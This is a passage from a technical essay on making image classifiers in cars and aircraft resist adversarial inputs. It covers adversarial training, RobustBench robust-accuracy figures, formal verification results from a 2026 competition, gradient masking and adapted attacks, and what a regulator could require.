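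For a cross-device attack, the certifier has to assume that the attacker has full access to their own unit and none to the victim's. If access to any unit ruled out certification, no product on general sale could pass, since anyone can buy one and take it apart. But a car maker can't assume the target unit is out of reach when the attacker owns the car, as with a driver who wants to fool the camera that checks whether they are watching the road. That driver has years of private access to the car and the legal right to open it.

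## What robust training and formal verification add

A driver who has had a car for years may eventually extract the model's weights from it. The system's remaining protections are then other sensors, run-time checks and the model's own resistance to altered inputs. Without relying on secrecy, developers can increase this resistance with adversarial training and, for some models, prove that no input change within a stated limit alters the answer.

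### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst permitted alteration of each example:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's.

For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution: the worst change lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The absolute values of the toy stop-sign classifier's weights (3, −2, 4 and −1) add up to 10, so changes of 0.03 can lower its score from 0.20 to −0.10. A classifier with weights 1, 0, 2 and 0 and a constant of −0.90 also gives the original picture a score of 0.20, but the same changes can lower it only to 0.11. However, this classifier ignores inputs 2 and 4, so it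 will make more mistakes on ordinary pictures if those inputs helped to tell stop signs from other signs.

For a neural network, the training program approximates the inner maximum with gradient steps. The standard methods compared in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) take 10 steps per picture, so training requires roughly 11 times as much computation. Taking a single step requires less computation but can fail completely. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with the fast gradient sign method classified 61.58% of attacked pictures correctly at a limit of 4/255. At 8/255, it classified 84.89% of ordinary pictures correctly but none of the attacked ones.

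### How robust are the best models?

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still gets right under attack. RobustBench measures it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that can use the model's weights. These were its figures in mid-2026:

| Model | Size limit | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, early adversarial training (2018) | 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
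| CIFAR-10, best | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, best | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from RobustBench, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the same model first in June. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which noted in July that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. The ImageNet figure may not be the highest reached. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported beating the previous record by 11.4 percentage points with a very large model trained on a very large dataset.

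On both datasets, the attacks still succeed on about 21% of the pictures that the best model otherwise gets right. If the attacks succeed independently, an attacker who could choose among ten such pictures would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that worked. These attacks make only small changes to the pictures, so the figures are little evidence of how well the model would resist stickers.

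How much accuracy robust models lose on ordinary inputs depends on the comparison. Bunzel compared robust models with undefended ones of the same architecture and found average losses of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. Recent models lose less. One on RobustBench has the same architecture as the undefended CIFAR-10 model in the table and loses only 2.6 points, but its developers added 20 million synthetic pictures to the training data. The best CIFAR-10 model used 300 million, or 6,000 for every real training picture. To do the same, a developer of a runway camera would need an image generator that draws runways well enough to train on.

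### How a verifier proves something

Formal verification tries to rule out every attack of a given kind, whereas AutoAttack can show only that four attacks failed. As Valentin describes it, an algorithm takes an input x, a set of permitted changes and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that no change in the set breaks the condition. For a runway camera, the condition might be that the estimated sideways position moves by less than half a metre.

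Most verifiers calculate how high and low each neuron's value can go, layer by layer. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, whose output must stay positive:

y = 0.2 + max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5)

| Range of x | First neuron | Second neuron | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.2 |

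The bound for the full range is too pessimistic because it combines the first neuron's lowest value with the second's highest, and no single x produces both. Splitting the range in two proves that y is always at least 0.2. The best current tools use tighter bounds but split in the same way. A large network may need far too many splits, and Valentin notes that the exact problem is NP-hard even for networks built from simple linear pieces.

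### Does it matter that the proved regions are tiny?

Valentin leaves verification out of the certification requirements for two conceptual reasons and one computational one. The first conceptual reason is that a proof covers very little of the input space. Suppose each of d inputs lies between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.1. The proved region around one example is then at most 0.2 wide in each direction, so its share of the space is

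0.2^d

For a model with ten inputs, the share is about one in ten million. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it is a decimal with more than 105,000 zeros after the point. Extending the proof from one example to a million would hardly change it.

But Valentin notes in a footnote that real pictures also fill only a tiny part of the space, so the share of them that the proofs cover may not shrink nearly as fast. Valentin knew of no study that had tested this.

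The reply seems right, since almost every point in that space is coloured noise that no camera will record. A developer can also estimate the share of real pictures for which the result can be proved by running the verifier on a random sample of them. If it succeeds for 60% of the sample, it should succeed for about 60% of new pictures from the same source, whatever fraction of the space they occupy.

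This still doesn't show whether the picture the aircraft has just taken is one of the 60%. In principle, the verifier could check each picture as it arrives. If no change of up to ε alters the answer for the received picture, the unaltered picture, which is at most ε away, must have the same answer. But verifiers are much too slow for this at present. The latest competition allowed 100 seconds for each CIFAR-100 picture, and a camera would take 3,000 more pictures in that time.

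### Proofs about realistic changes

Valentin's other conceptual objection, which is harder to answer, is that an l_p ball, the set of all changes up to size ε, describes neither natural disturbances nor what an attacker would really do. It leaves out stickers and includes countless noise patterns that nobody could produce in front of a camera. Because the proof has to cover all that noise, it often works only for a very small ε.

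The method does not require an l_p ball, and researchers have tried more meaningful sets. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes two that are close to Valentin's subject. One consists of the pixel changes caused by moving an indoor camera. The best tools settled 99 of 100 cases, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

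The other concerns an aircraft taxiing by camera. Its designers joined the controller to a network that generates pictures, so the combined model's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 cases. With only four inputs, a proof can cover a meaningful range of positions and headings, which also deals with the problem of tiny regions. However, the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and a generator trained without adversarial patterns on the tarmac is unlikely to produce them.

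### What verifiers could do in 2021 and 2026

Valentin's computational objection relied on the 2021 round of the same competition. For each of the competition's nine sets of problems, exactly one tool verified every case. But the main photograph classifier had at most four residual blocks, the building units of a ResNet, and was 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the ResNets in ordinary use. Its images were 32 by 32 pixels, and the perturbation limit was 1/255.

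In 2026, the best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main competition (93.8%). "Settled" doesn't mean that the model was safe: the tool proved 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. These are some of its results:

| Network | Weights | Permitted changes | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of 5 inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
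| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 1/255 to 15/255 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to all pixels | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | From one pixel to all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone is therefore no longer the barrier that Valentin described. The larger CIFAR-100 network is almost a standard ResNet-18, and the α,β-CROWN team, which contributed these cases, had removed the easiest pictures. VGG-16 is more than five times the size of ResNet-50, although some of its cases allow only one pixel to change. The traffic-sign result is less encouraging because no tool proved any of the cases.

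The larger problem is that the networks that verifiers handle well aren't very accurate. Ladner and colleagues also give results for image classifiers that their developers trained specifically to make proofs easier, with up to 1,000 seconds per picture:

| Dataset and limit | Ordinary accuracy | Proved correct | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
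| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At a limit of 8/255, an infinitely fast verifier could raise proved accuracy from 35.49% to at most 36.83%. The best adversarially trained model reaches 73.71% robust accuracy at the same limit, though without a proof, and classifies far more ordinary pictures correctly. Progress has also been slow, as a 2020 model on the RobustBench list already had a proved accuracy of 32.24%.

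A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. One competing tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's result is hard to assess because the α,β-CROWN team, which contributed these cases, had removed nearly all the pictures with known adversarial examples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

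### When a hidden gradient looks like robustness

Most defences come without a proof, so developers have to rely on attacks to test them, and a failed attack may only mean that the attack was unsuitable. Suppose the toy classifier multiplies its score by 1,000 before converting it to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1000 · 0.20))

The computer rounds this to exactly 1 and the gradient of the loss to 0. The fast gradient sign method then leaves the image unchanged, so the classifier appears robust. But its answer depends only on whether the score is positive, so the same changes of 0.03 still fool it. An attacker who knows about the multiplication can leave it out when computing the gradient. The multiplication doesn't affect hard-label attacks.

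Real defences have hidden their gradients in less obvious ways, such as rounding, randomness or layers without a useful gradient. RobustBench lists several defences whose results fell when researchers adapted the attack. Three of the entries below use MeanSparse, which modifies the internal signals of an adversarially trained model. The other adds a component based on differential equations.

| Addition | Robust accuracy without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, adapted attack |
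|---|---|---|---|
| Differential equations, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, best model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, another model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all four cases, the apparent gain disappeared. The table gives no evidence that the additions helped, though it doesn't prove that they did harm, because the models without them have been tested against fewer tailored attacks. The best ImageNet model also uses MeanSparse, and its 62.12% comes from AutoAttack alone, so that figure may also be slightly too high. The adapted attacks on MeanSparse replaced the added step with a smoother one when computing the gradient. The attack on the differential-equation model reused adversarial examples made on the underlying model.

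Automated checks can catch some of these problems. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a testing tool that checks for hidden gradients before it measures robustness, partly by comparing white-box attacks with attacks that use only the model's answers. An attacker with the weights should do at least as well as one without them, so a white-box attack that does worse suggests hidden gradients. But a fixed set of tests can't anticipate every new defence, so somebody who understands the defence still has to try to break it.

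Access controls such as encrypting the weights or moving them into a TEE hide the gradient much as the factor of 1,000 does, so the robustness test should use the unprotected model.

### Can a robust model do without access control?

Formal verification can occasionally protect a model even from an attacker who has read its weights. If a verifier has proved that no input in a given range makes a collision-avoidance network give the wrong advice, the attacker can't find such an input in that range. This assumes that the verifier is correct and that rounding on the aircraft's computer doesn't change the result. Verification works best for models with only a few inputs.

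Neither adversarial training nor formal verification is good enough for cameras yet. Adversarial training leaves about a fifth of correctly classified pictures vulnerable to very small changes, and proofs are available mainly for less accurate models. A determined attacker with the weights can try more pictures or make a larger change. In the VeilNN experiments, adversarial training stopped none of the attacks when all devices carried the same model. It can still make attacks harder by forcing attackers to use larger changes, which are perhaps easier to notice.

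Unlike obfuscation, this protection remains after the weights leak. It also applies in the open cell of Valentin's table, where the attacker queries their own unit and changes the scene. That is a good reason to require some robustness testing, even though Valentin saw no reasonable general standard for it. A regulator could set a minimum robust accuracy at a stated limit and ask for an attack designed by people who know the defence.
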